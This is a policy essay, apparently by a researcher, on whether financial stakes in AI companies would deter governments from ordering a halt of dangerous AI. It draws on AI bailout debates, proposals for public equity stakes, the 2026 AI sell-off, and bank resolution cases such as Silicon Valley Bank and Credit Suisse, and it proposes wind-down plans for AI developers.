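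On November 20, after a sharp fall in AI shares, the Revolving Door Project went further and asked Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry "under any circumstance" (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Hauser said that if AI companies sought help, the answer should be "not one dollar more" (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog urges Democrats to rule out any federal bailout of AI industry*, 2026).

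These promises have the same time-inconsistency problem as pledges not to bail out banks, since they are easiest to make before a crisis. The Casar–Waters resolution would be nonbinding and would not change the laws on federal financial assistance. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research center, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to do if the AI bubble bursts*, that lawmakers should prepare their policies before the crash. If Congress already had a plan for helping households, it would have less reason to help shareholders.

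### Proposals for public ownership

While some politicians were ruling out rescues, others wanted the government to share in the industry's profits. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold diversified investments, including AI companies and businesses in the wider economy. The aim was to include people who have no money invested in financial markets, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

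President Trump took up a similar idea in June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. The companies might hand over shares voluntarily, and the government might pay dividends to all households, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. By July, Altman was proposing that each leading AI company contribute 5 percent of its shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. He had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025.

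Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill under which the government would own 50 percent of AI companies and could block decisions that might harm Americans. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, objected more to the power this would give the government than to the cost. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion" in which officials could use AI for surveillance and to enforce political conformity.

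Trump had named Anthropic as a company in which the government might take a stake, but Anthropic was "sitting it out," according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In October 2025, however, Anthropic had listed national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly.

By late November 2026, the administration already held stakes in 41 private businesses, ranging from small mining companies to the chip maker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Charles (2026) reported in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* that Trump was then considering a stake in Nvidia and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against it. At Nvidia's mid-November value of $3.6 trillion, even a 1 percent stake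 would cost $36 billion.

### What a government shareholder would lose in a halt

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it stops the companies from operating. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may see such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the question of regulatory conflicts.

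The government's conflict of interest would depend on the size of its stake. The Open Markets Institute puts OpenAI's value at $840 billion in early 2026, and Anthropic was worth about $1.58 trillion on December 3. A 5 percent stake in both companies would be worth $121 billion. If a halt cut their value by 69 percent, as *Financial costs of an AI pause* assumes for developers, the government would lose about $83 billion, or 0.26 percent of GDP. With the 50 percent stake that Sanders proposed, it would lose about $835 billion.

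Voters would hardly feel the loss if the fund held a 5 percent stake. If it paid out 4 percent of its value each year, each US household would receive about $36, and the halt would take away $25 of that. With a 50 percent stake, each household would receive about $360 a year and lose about $250 of it. People might well protest at losing that much, especially if they had come to count on a larger payment as the companies grew.

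Diversification would reduce the conflict. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and cutting it is politically risky. But the fund invests around the world, so a fall in the value of oil companies does limited damage to the next payment. OpenAI's April proposal for a broad fund is better in this respect than a fund that holds only donated shares in a few developers.

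Even without owning shares, the federal government has an interest in AI companies' profits because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. AI developers have so far had little profit to tax, but a government that expects large revenues later already has something to lose from a halt. A 5 percent stake would add to this conflict of interest and make any loss from a halt more visible, since newspapers could report the fund's value every day.

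Officials' own investments are more troubling than the public stake would be. CBS News reported that Trump had owned millions of dollars in Nvidia shares while pushing for a step that made the stock rise sharply. A president has a stronger reason to avoid a halt if he would lose his own money than if the government would lose a little revenue.

Ownership can also give a government more control, but only if the shares come with enough votes. A shareholder with 5 percent can't stop a training run. When the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Small shareholders in a listed company also learn little that other investors don't. The government would learn far more about danger from outside evaluators with the same access to a developer's models as its employees than from owning a block of shares.

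The Sanders stake would give the government enough control to order a pause without first winning a lawsuit. But each new administration would inherit that control. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives were already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. A later president could use the government's shareholder votes to speed up AI development.

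The government can obtain a veto over a company's decisions without taking a financial interest. In June 2025 it received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays no dividends but lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block a training run or a release, and they would lose nothing if the company's value fell. However, the administration reportedly used its power over U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois mill running, and a veto would not help much in halting dangerous AI if officials mostly wanted to protect production.

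General Motors is a partial test of whether owning a company makes a government protect its dangerous products. The US Treasury owned about 61 percent of GM after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The defect was eventually linked to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials had decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and again in 2010. GM employees had also known about the problem for years without reporting it. Government ownership is therefore not needed to explain why the recall came so late.

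The public owners of German power companies also differed in whether they resisted closures. These cases suggest that a stake influences officials but does not determine the outcome. A small, diversified fund would probably do little to prevent an AI halt, but a large stake in a few developers, with regular payments to voters, would be a much more serious obstacle.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell sharply that autumn without any safety order. On November 5 the Nasdaq composite dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. It had not recovered a month after its worst day, closing at 24,187 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a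 Second Straight Month* (2026).

Investors doubted that AI spending would pay for itself and worried about how companies were financing it, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier would slow data center construction.

By mid-November, Nvidia's shareholders alone had lost about $1.4 trillion, roughly 25 times as much as Boeing's lost in 2019. If households cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by at most $28 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP, so the economy can apparently absorb a very large loss at one company.

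The fall in shares was probably not the main cause of the weak job market in November. US employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and unemployment was 4.0 percent, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The survey counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, which was only a week after the worst day on the stock market. Households usually take much longer than that to cut their spending, so the effect on jobs may not appear until 2027.

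Lending does not seem to have frozen as it did in 2008. The Federal Reserve still described the banking system as sound on November 13, although much of its data predated the crash. Six days later, Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of new shares, which it could hardly have done if investors had stopped funding AI altogether. The sale is weaker evidence that funding remained available to data center builders with heavy debts and few tenants.

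Officials did help the industry during these weeks. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe several measures as covert bailouts:

- In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, effectively exempted some data center debt from important rules, making it easier to package and sell to investors.
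- On November 12 the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- Later in November the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law.

The timing only partly fits the bailout interpretation. The change to the debt rules came before the November sell-off, and the industry had wanted easier permits for years. The White House presented the liability limits as an update to aging rules. Only the last two measures could have been responses to the sell-off, and no public evidence shows that share prices prompted either. Stronger evidence against the bailout interpretation is that two critics who were looking for bailouts found no emergency purchase of shares or guarantee of AI companies' debts.

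Trump's interest in having the government buy Nvidia shares is the closest thing to open support for AI stocks. A large purchase would raise the share price, but the reports link the idea to national security and the race to develop AI, and his Treasury secretary opposed it. For at least the first month, the administration let shareholders bear a loss far larger than those that preceded many corporate rescues.

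This is evidence against the claim that officials cannot tolerate a large fall in AI shares. It is weaker evidence that they would keep a halt in place, because lifting a halt might restore prices, whereas no single decision could have done so in November 2026.

### The votes against data centers

The November elections also showed that voters could put pressure on AI companies. By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers. They sided against the data centers in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Democrats also won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

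Opponents of data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These are local concerns, and a data center rejected by one town may be built in the next county. A voter can therefore oppose a local project and still want the AI shares in a retirement account to rise. The results do not show that people would accept a stock market crash to prevent an AI disaster.

They do show that support for the industry is weak where its drawbacks are easy to see. Many of these voters were worried about the data center construction that supports AI share prices, so a politician who slowed it would please some people but anger investors. If the public came to fear AI systems as strongly as it dislikes data centers, officials considering a halt would face pressure from the public as well as from investors.

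National politicians have not simply followed the local votes. About two weeks after the election, the Senate passed the permitting bill, which critics say would help data centers get built. The bill also covers other energy projects, so support for it is not necessarily support for AI. But diffuse public dislike of data centers evidently did not stop senators from backing policies the industry wanted. Supporters of a halt would need voters who cared enough about the danger to watch what Congress did.

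### Refusing a bailout and ordering a halt

Politicians' opposition to bailouts is poor evidence that they would order a halt, because refusing a rescue requires no action and ordering a halt does. But it suggests that many of them would be comfortable letting AI shareholders lose money, which removes one reason to hesitate.

Decisions about rescuing AI companies and halting dangerous AI are most closely linked when a bailout is covert. If officials support a struggling developer by limiting its liability for hacks or relaxing its safety rules, they help its investors and tolerate more danger at the same time. Such help costs no public money at first and attracts less attention than a loan. An open bailout with strict safety conditions, by contrast, might keep a company alive while its most dangerous model stayed off. Regulators' leniency toward AI companies in a downturn would therefore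 be better evidence than such a bailout that the companies' weight in stock markets makes it politically infeasible to halt dangerous AI.

A strict ban on rescues could make a halt harder. The Revolving Door Project aimed its demand to refuse public funds "under any circumstance" at companies that had made bad investments. If the same rule applied to a company that the government had closed, it might rule out paying staff to keep essential services running or to secure the model weights. Officials who expected a chaotic closure would be slower to order one. The Casar–Waters resolution is more useful here because it would let AI companies fail while protecting workers and retirement savings. An official who ordered a halt would have to answer for the losses of those workers and savers.

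## Bank living wills and their test in March 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments passed laws meant to let a giant bank fail without a rescue or a wider crisis. The largest banks now file living wills, plans for how they could fail in this way. If a bank fails, authorities can put it through resolution, a legal process in which they take it over, impose losses on its investors and keep its essential services running. A government that can close a company without wrecking the economy has less reason to avoid closing it. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed nine days apart, and officials resorted to emergency measures both times.

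### Why bankruptcy did not suit banks

In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court stops creditors from collecting what they are owed while a judge decides who gets what, so an airline, for example, can keep flying. A bank has more trouble operating through bankruptcy because much of what it owes is money that customers and other financial companies expect to have back the next day.

When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, bankruptcy law did not freeze most of its derivatives, so trading partners canceled hundreds of thousands of them and kept the collateral. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In London, hedge funds could not get back assets they had left with Lehman's European arm. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay savers a full dollar per share, and investors rushed to leave similar funds. Lehman's creditors received their first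 payment in April 2012.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits up to $250,000, could already take over an insured bank on a Friday and reopen it on Monday. But it had no such power over investment banks, insurers or the parent companies of banks. When AIG was about to fail, officials could choose only between another bankruptcy and a rescue, and they lent it $85 billion.

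The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to give officials better choices. Title I requires large banks to prepare for an ordinary bankruptcy. Title II gives the FDIC power to take over a failing financial company if bankruptcy would do too much damage.

### What a living will contains

Section 165(d) of the act covers bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $250 billion in assets. It also covers some smaller ones that regulators consider risky, large foreign banks with US operations, and any other financial company that regulators designate. Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve (2025) reported that the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones filed plans in July 2025. Each plan has a public part and a confidential part.

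The plan has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law, without a bailout. The bank first identifies its critical functions, the services whose sudden loss would harm people or firms outside the company, such as processing other banks' payments. It then has to show which of its legal entities performs each function. A global bank may have thousands of subsidiaries, and the one that holds a customer's account may depend on another for its software and on a third for its staff. If the subsidiary that employs the programmers goes bankrupt, payments may stop even if the subsidiary that handles them is healthy. Banks have therefore moved shared services into separately funded companies and rewritten contracts so that suppliers cannot cancel them when the parent fails.

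Banks must also estimate how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need to survive the parent's failure, and arrange to provide it before the money runs out. Much of this work concerns foreign regulators. If a New York bank plans to use $10 billion held by its London subsidiary to pay debts at home, British regulators might refuse to let the money leave, to protect British customers. For its plan to be usable, the bank has to assume they will refuse and keep enough money in both places.

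The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. They can find a "shortcoming," which the bank should fix in its next plan, or a "deficiency," which means the plan is not credible or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. A bank that fails to correct a deficiency can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth and activities. If it still has not complied after two years, regulators can order it to sell parts of its business.

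Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. That December they found Wells Fargo's revised plan inadequate and barred the bank from setting up foreign banking units or buying nonbank companies. They lifted the ban four months later. They have never ordered a bank to sell assets or operations. In 2024 the FDIC found a deficiency in Citigroup's plan for unwinding its derivatives, but the Federal Reserve considered the problem a shortcoming, which is less serious. The law requires both agencies to agree on a deficiency, so Citigroup received only the lesser finding.

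The review of the July 2025 plans found no shortcomings or deficiencies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Ten years of revisions may have made the plans better, or regulators may have become more lenient. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the important details are confidential and none of these banks has failed since it began filing plans.

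### How a Title II takeover would work

Title II is a "back-up" to bankruptcy, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Authorities can use it only if they determine that the company's failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend the takeover of a banking group. The Treasury secretary consults the president and makes the decision. If the company's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review it.
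2. The FDIC takes over the parent company and removes the managers responsible for its failure. The subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments stay open.
3. The FDIC moves the parent's assets, mainly its ownership of those subsidiaries, into a temporary bridge company. It leaves the old shares and the parent's long-term debt behind.
4. If private lenders will not fund the bridge company, the FDIC borrows from the Treasury. During the first 30 days it can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed company's assets, or $200 billion for a company with $2 trillion.
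5. The FDIC values the business and gives the old parent's creditors shares in a new private company in place of their debts.

The FDIC normally has five years to repay the Treasury. If the failed company's assets do not raise enough, the FDIC must charge other large financial companies for the rest, so by law taxpayers bear no final loss. Taxpayers still carry risk until the loans are repaid, which is why critics call them a bailout. The loans do supply liquidity as a bailout would, but a Title II takeover would wipe out shareholders, which many of the 2008 rescues did not do.

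Officials have never used Title II. In April 2024 the FDIC published its most detailed account yet of how it would do so. Its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, admitted that until the agency had used it successfully on a global US bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done," as the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

### A bail-in with round numbers

The exchange of debt for shares is called a bail-in, because the bank's own creditors cover its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets. It owes $80 billion to depositors and $12 billion to holders of its long-term bonds, which leaves $8 billion for shareholders. Then $10 billion of its loans go bad.

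| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Owed to depositors | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Owed to bondholders | $12 billion | $12 billion | nothing |
| Left for shareholders | $8 billion | −$2 billion | $10 billion |

After the loss, the bank owes $2 billion more than it has. The authorities cancel the old shares and turn all $12 billion of bonds into new shares. The bondholders now own a bank with $10 billion of capital, so they have lost $2 billion, or about 17 percent. Depositors have lost nothing, and the bank is better capitalized than it was before the crisis. In the US system, the parent company issues the bonds and its subsidiary holds the deposits, but the losses fall in the same order.

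The bonds have to be long-term, because investors who could demand their money immediately would withdraw it before the authorities intervened. Since 2019 the eight largest US banks have had to keep a minimum amount of such debt. In the example, shares and bonds together could absorb a loss of up to $20 billion, and any loss beyond that would fall on depositors.

A bail-in does not produce cash, however. If depositors still distrusted the bank on Monday and withdrew $30 billion, the bank would have to find that money the same day, and it could not sell ordinary loans that quickly. It would need to borrow, most likely from the central bank or the government.

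### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, because most customers kept far more there than the $250,000 insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, the bank disclosed that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds, and it tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the morning of March 10, when California regulators closed the bank.

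The FDIC normally has to resolve a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least, so uninsured depositors usually share the losses. On Sunday, March 12, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended a systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Biden. The exception let the FDIC protect every deposit, however large. Officials did the same for Signature Bank, which New York had closed that day. The Federal Reserve also began lending to other banks against bonds at their face value, although their market value was lower.

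Officials said they were acting to strengthen public confidence in the banking system. Many other regional banks had uninsured deposits and losses on bonds, and their customers might have withdrawn their money on Monday if Silicon Valley Bank's customers had lost theirs. Start-ups also needed their deposits to pay staff. The FDIC estimated in 2023 that protecting the uninsured depositors at the two banks cost about $16 billion, which it recovered through a special charge on mostly larger banks.

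The officials did not rescue shareholders. The bank's parent, worth about $16 billion two days before the closure, filed for ordinary bankruptcy on March 17, and its shareholders lost nearly everything. The Bank of England used its own resolution powers to sell the bank's British arm to HSBC for £1 before business opened on Monday, and HSBC's money protected depositors there.

Silicon Valley Bank was a poor test of the system Congress had built for the largest banks. Its parent was below the $250 billion threshold and filed no plan under section 165(d), though the original $50 billion threshold would have required one. It was also too small for the rule on long-term debt. The bank itself was subject to a separate FDIC rule for insured banks with at least $50 billion in assets, which the Federal Register (2024) traces to 2012. It filed its first plan under that rule in December 2022, three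 months before it failed.

But the case casts doubt on whether regulators can decide in advance which companies are too big to fail. For years they had treated Silicon Valley Bank as too small to need the strictest rules, and over one weekend they decided that its depositors' losses could endanger the whole banking system. Their decision depended on the condition of other banks as well as Silicon Valley Bank's size.

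### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a much more direct test. It was one of 30 banks that international regulators considered important to the global financial system, and it had spent years preparing for resolution. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had a plan for resolving it, and the bank had issued more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds that the authorities could convert into shares.

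Customers had been leaving Credit Suisse since the previous autumn, after years of scandals and losses. On March 15, 2023, the chairman of its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, said the Saudi bank would not invest more, and Credit Suisse's share price fell by almost a quarter. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 50 billion francs in loans that night, but withdrawals continued. On Sunday, March 19, the government announced that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs in shares. The government used emergency powers to let the sale go ahead without a shareholder vote.

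The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in further loans, half of them with a government guarantee. The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. UBS gave up these guarantees in August 2023, and taxpayers lost nothing on them. Credit Suisse's shareholders received less than half of what their shares had been worth on Friday, though they would have received nothing under the resolution plan.

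Swiss Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter said afterwards that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis. A bail-in would also have addressed at most part of the problem. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, but customers were leaving because they no longer trusted it. More capital might not have persuaded them to stay, whereas a sale put the bank under a stronger owner before Asian markets opened.

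The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, reviewed the failures in October 2023. It concluded that a bail-in of Credit Suisse had been feasible and that the international framework was sound. But it also found that a bank in resolution needs a dependable public source of cash. Authorities had not settled how a bail-in would comply with securities law in other countries, especially the United States, and they needed to prepare several options for each bank, including combinations of them. The board had designed much of the framework it was judging, so its criticisms are more persuasive than its general approval.

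The lack of a source of cash was especially serious. Dodd-Frank had given the FDIC a line of credit from the Treasury in 2010, but Switzerland was still preparing a law on guaranteed central bank loans when Credit Suisse collapsed, so its government had to authorize the loans by emergency decree.

In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's collapse mainly on years of mismanagement at the bank and credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis. But it criticized the government and parliament for strengthening the rules on large banks too slowly, and FINMA for granting Credit Suisse relief from capital rules in 2017, which made the parent bank look stronger than it was. The relief is a clear example of forbearance toward a company that seemed too important to fail, and it left officials with a weaker bank to deal with in 2023.

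### The dispute over the canceled bonds

To complete the sale, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel about 16.5 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay higher interest because the bank can write them off in a crisis. Canceling them reduced what the combined bank would owe, which helps explain why UBS was willing to buy a troubled competitor. Shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does, but Credit Suisse's shareholders kept 3 billion francs while the owners of AT1 bonds got nothing.

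About 3,000 bondholders appealed, and in October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after certain events, and the court held that none had occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the state's loans had given it cash without changing its capital. The court also held that taking the bondholders' property required a clear basis in law. The emergency decree that the government had amended on the day of the sale did not provide one, and was unconstitutional in several respects.

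The ruling did not restore the bonds or award any money. FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, according to Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds*, and UBS announced an appeal too. The Federal Administrative Court then put its other AT1 cases on hold until the Supreme Court decides this one, according to its *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025). UBS expected no liability and set aside no money, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025). If bondholders recovered the full 16.5 billion francs from the state, the bill would be about 2 percent of Switzerland's annual GDP.

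Other courts have since favored the government. In July 2026 a New York appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland, Frank (2026) reports in *CS-Übernahme*. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a damages claim against the state, according to Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*.

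A Supreme Court ruling made public in October 2026 also upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses, reversing a decision by the lower court that had ruled for the bondholders. The Supreme Court found that the lower court had read the law too narrowly and overlooked lawmakers' intent, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bondholders' AT1 case was still pending on October 22. The bonus ruling makes a victory for FINMA somewhat more likely, but the bondholders have arguments that the bankers did not, including the wording of their contracts.

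German states had shut reactors in 2011 on a similarly weak legal basis, and courts took years to resolve the resulting disputes. In both countries, the emergency decision still took effect immediately. A defective order may be expensive later, but lawsuits this slow seldom stop officials from acting in an emergency.

### Whether the plans failed

Critics can point out that a resolution plan is meant for the collapse of a giant bank, and that the Swiss government chose not to use the plan when one collapsed. Instead, it wrote new law in a few days, put public money at risk, and gave shareholders 3 billion francs that the plan would have denied them. The sale left Switzerland with a single global bank, UBS, whose balance sheet is larger than the country's annual GDP. If UBS fails, no Swiss competitor will be large enough to buy it, so the government will find a rescue harder to refuse, for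 the reason Acharya and Yorulmazer gave.

Defenders reply that preparation made the sale possible. UBS called the cancellation of the bonds "an integral part of the rescue transaction," according to Family Wealth Report. The authorities could cancel the bonds because investors had agreed years earlier to hold debt that could absorb losses. The threat of resolution also strengthened the authorities' position in the negotiations. Credit Suisse's directors probably accepted a low price because shareholders would have received nothing under the resolution plan. Customers kept access to their accounts and payments, and investors lost around 20 billion francs, including the fall in the value of the shares since Friday.

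The defense is right about who bore the losses, but it relies heavily on the AT1 write-off. If the Supreme Court agrees that FINMA had no right to cancel the bonds, the authorities financed the sale partly with property they had taken unlawfully, and the years of preparation deserve less credit. The authorities also didn't use the more than 50 billion francs of ordinary bail-in bonds that were central to the resolution plan, so that part of the plan remains untested.

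In both failures, officials let the owners lose most or all of their money but did not let depositors lose any. They were willing to impose large losses on investors once they believed that the services people relied on would continue, but they would not take even a moderate risk of a run on other banks. This is fairly encouraging for a planned closure in which only shareholders lose money, and discouraging for one that might cut off customers or lenders.

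### Whether investors still expect rescues

Bond prices can be used to estimate how likely investors think a bailout is. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of becoming insolvent each year, and its bondholders would then lose 60 percent of their money without a bailout. They should ask for about 0.6 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If they think the government would bail them out half the time, they should ask for only 0.3 points. If bondholders start demanding more interest from a bank whose risk of insolvency has not risen, they probably think a bailout has become less likely.

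Using this approach, the economists Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that, for the same estimated risk of insolvency, large US banks paid much more to borrow after Lehman's failure than before. They concluded that creditors now saw a bailout as much less likely. The result depends on measuring insolvency risk correctly, and investors may have become warier of banks for other reasons. Still, credit rating agencies reached a similar judgment. In 2013 Moody's stopped raising the ratings of large US bank holding companies on the assumption that the government would support their bondholders.

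A 2021 Financial Stability Board evaluation found that the largest banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since the reforms but not disappeared. Both studies cover periods before March 2023. That month's events probably left bondholders expecting losses, since AT1 bonds at other banks fell sharply on the Monday after the Credit Suisse sale. Large depositors, however, had reason to expect that they would not lose money. Many customers of small US banks moved their money to the largest ones that month, either because they considered those banks safer or because they expected the government to protect them.

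The reforms thus seem to have weakened the promise of rescue for long-term creditors, their main target, but much less so for uninsured depositors. Some moral hazard therefore remains, even if shareholders and bondholders are not rescued.

### Looser rules in the United States, stricter ones in Switzerland

In 2024 the FDIC strengthened its rule on plans for individual insured banks, drawing partly on the previous year's failures. By 2025, under new leadership, it had eased its review of the plans. It told banks with at least $100 billion in assets that it would not reject their plans because of the strategy they chose, and that it did not intend to verify all their abilities and projections, according to Law360's *Key Aspects Of FDIC's Resolution Planning FAQ*. It also planned to give banks at least three months' notice before testing them. Silicon Valley Bank closed two days after announcing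 a loss, so a test that a bank has three months to prepare for is weak evidence of how it would cope with a run.

In November 2025, US regulators also reduced the minimum long-term debt that the largest banks must have, as part of a wider change to capital rules. By the end of 2025, they had still not finalized a 2023 proposal to require such debt from banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank.

Some officials doubt the whole living-will process. Jonathan Gould heads the OCC, which supervises national banks, and sits on the FDIC's board. In a May statement, he said he abstained from the vote on the largest banks' living wills because of "fundamental issues with the current resolution planning processes" (OCC, 2026). He had described legal and conceptual objections in a speech five months earlier. A government planning to rely on living wills in an emergency would want its own bank supervisors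 to believe in them.

In April 2026 Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, moved the other way by sending parliament a bill that would require Swiss parent banks to finance their foreign subsidiaries entirely with shareholders' capital. The banks can currently finance about half of the value of these subsidiaries with debt. According to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), Credit Suisse had too little capital behind its foreign subsidiaries, which contributed significantly to its inability to recover without help.

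Suppose a parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at $40 billion, and the subsidiary then loses $10 billion of that value, which reduces the parent's capital by the same amount. If the parent has to hold capital equal to half the subsidiary's value, its requirement falls by only $5 billion, which leaves it $5 billion worse off against its requirement just when it needs to raise money. If it has to hold capital equal to the subsidiary's full value, the requirement also falls by $10 billion, so the loss creates no shortfall. A bank in trouble could then sell a foreign business cheaply without weakening the parent's capital position.

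Only UBS would have to change much under the new rules. The Federal Council estimated that they would add about $20 billion to the capital of UBS's parent bank. If the rules had applied at the start of 2026, UBS would have been about $9 billion short. The government proposed giving it seven years to comply. FINMA (2026) supported the bill but also wanted stronger powers to intervene before a bank is in crisis. The government postponed changes to AT1 bonds, the instrument at the center of the Credit Suisse dispute, to wait for international developments.

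UBS and large business associations campaigned for a weaker version that would let the bank cover up to half of the requirement with AT1 bonds. On September 23 the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, rejected it and voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent backing with shareholders' capital, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). In the example above, that would leave a gap of $1 billion. A committee of the lower house backed the same figure on November 24, and UBS's shares fell slightly, according to *Lex UBS* (2026). In *Banking stability in Switzerland* (2026), UBS called the proposal "a further excessive tightening". Parliament had not finished with the bill at that point.

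If the capital requirement becomes law, Switzerland will have imposed a large cost on its most important bank over the bank's objections. Lawmakers had the recent collapse of Credit Suisse in mind and could spread the cost over years. Demanding the same capital during a run on the bank would be far harder.

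## What a wind-down plan for an AI developer would need

Bank resolution replaces a failing bank's owners and keeps its services running, whereas a safety halt has to stop all or part of a service and may leave the owners in place. A developer that withdraws one dangerous model could remain profitable under the same managers and shareholders. A plan for an AI halt would still serve the same purpose as a bank's living will. Officials have less reason to delay an order if they know that hospitals and payment systems will keep working.

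*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of Basel III, the international rules that bank regulators wrote after 2008, to AI. Capital requirements become required spending on safety tests and audits. The stricter rules for the most important banks become a tier of "systemically important AI institutions." Living wills become plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency, and Mehta expects writing them to expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta does not list what such a plan should contain, but bank living wills are a useful starting point.

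### Which parts of a living will carry over

| Part of a bank's living will | In a plan for an AI halt |
|---|---|
| Map of critical functions | Carries over, but most of the functions are inside customers' businesses |
| Cash to keep essential work going | Carries over, to pay for security staff and substitutes |
| Contracts that suppliers cannot cancel | Carries over for cloud and security suppliers |
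| Services that stay open through the weekend | Reversed: the dangerous service closes and customers move elsewhere |
| Sale to a healthy competitor | Reversed for the dangerous model, possible for the rest of the business |
| Owners lose their shares and managers their jobs | Optional, unless the company also runs out of money |

A developer's customer contracts should also let it cut off a model without notice. Customers would then know in advance that they need a substitute. This differs from bank resolution, where the bank has to keep its promises to depositors.

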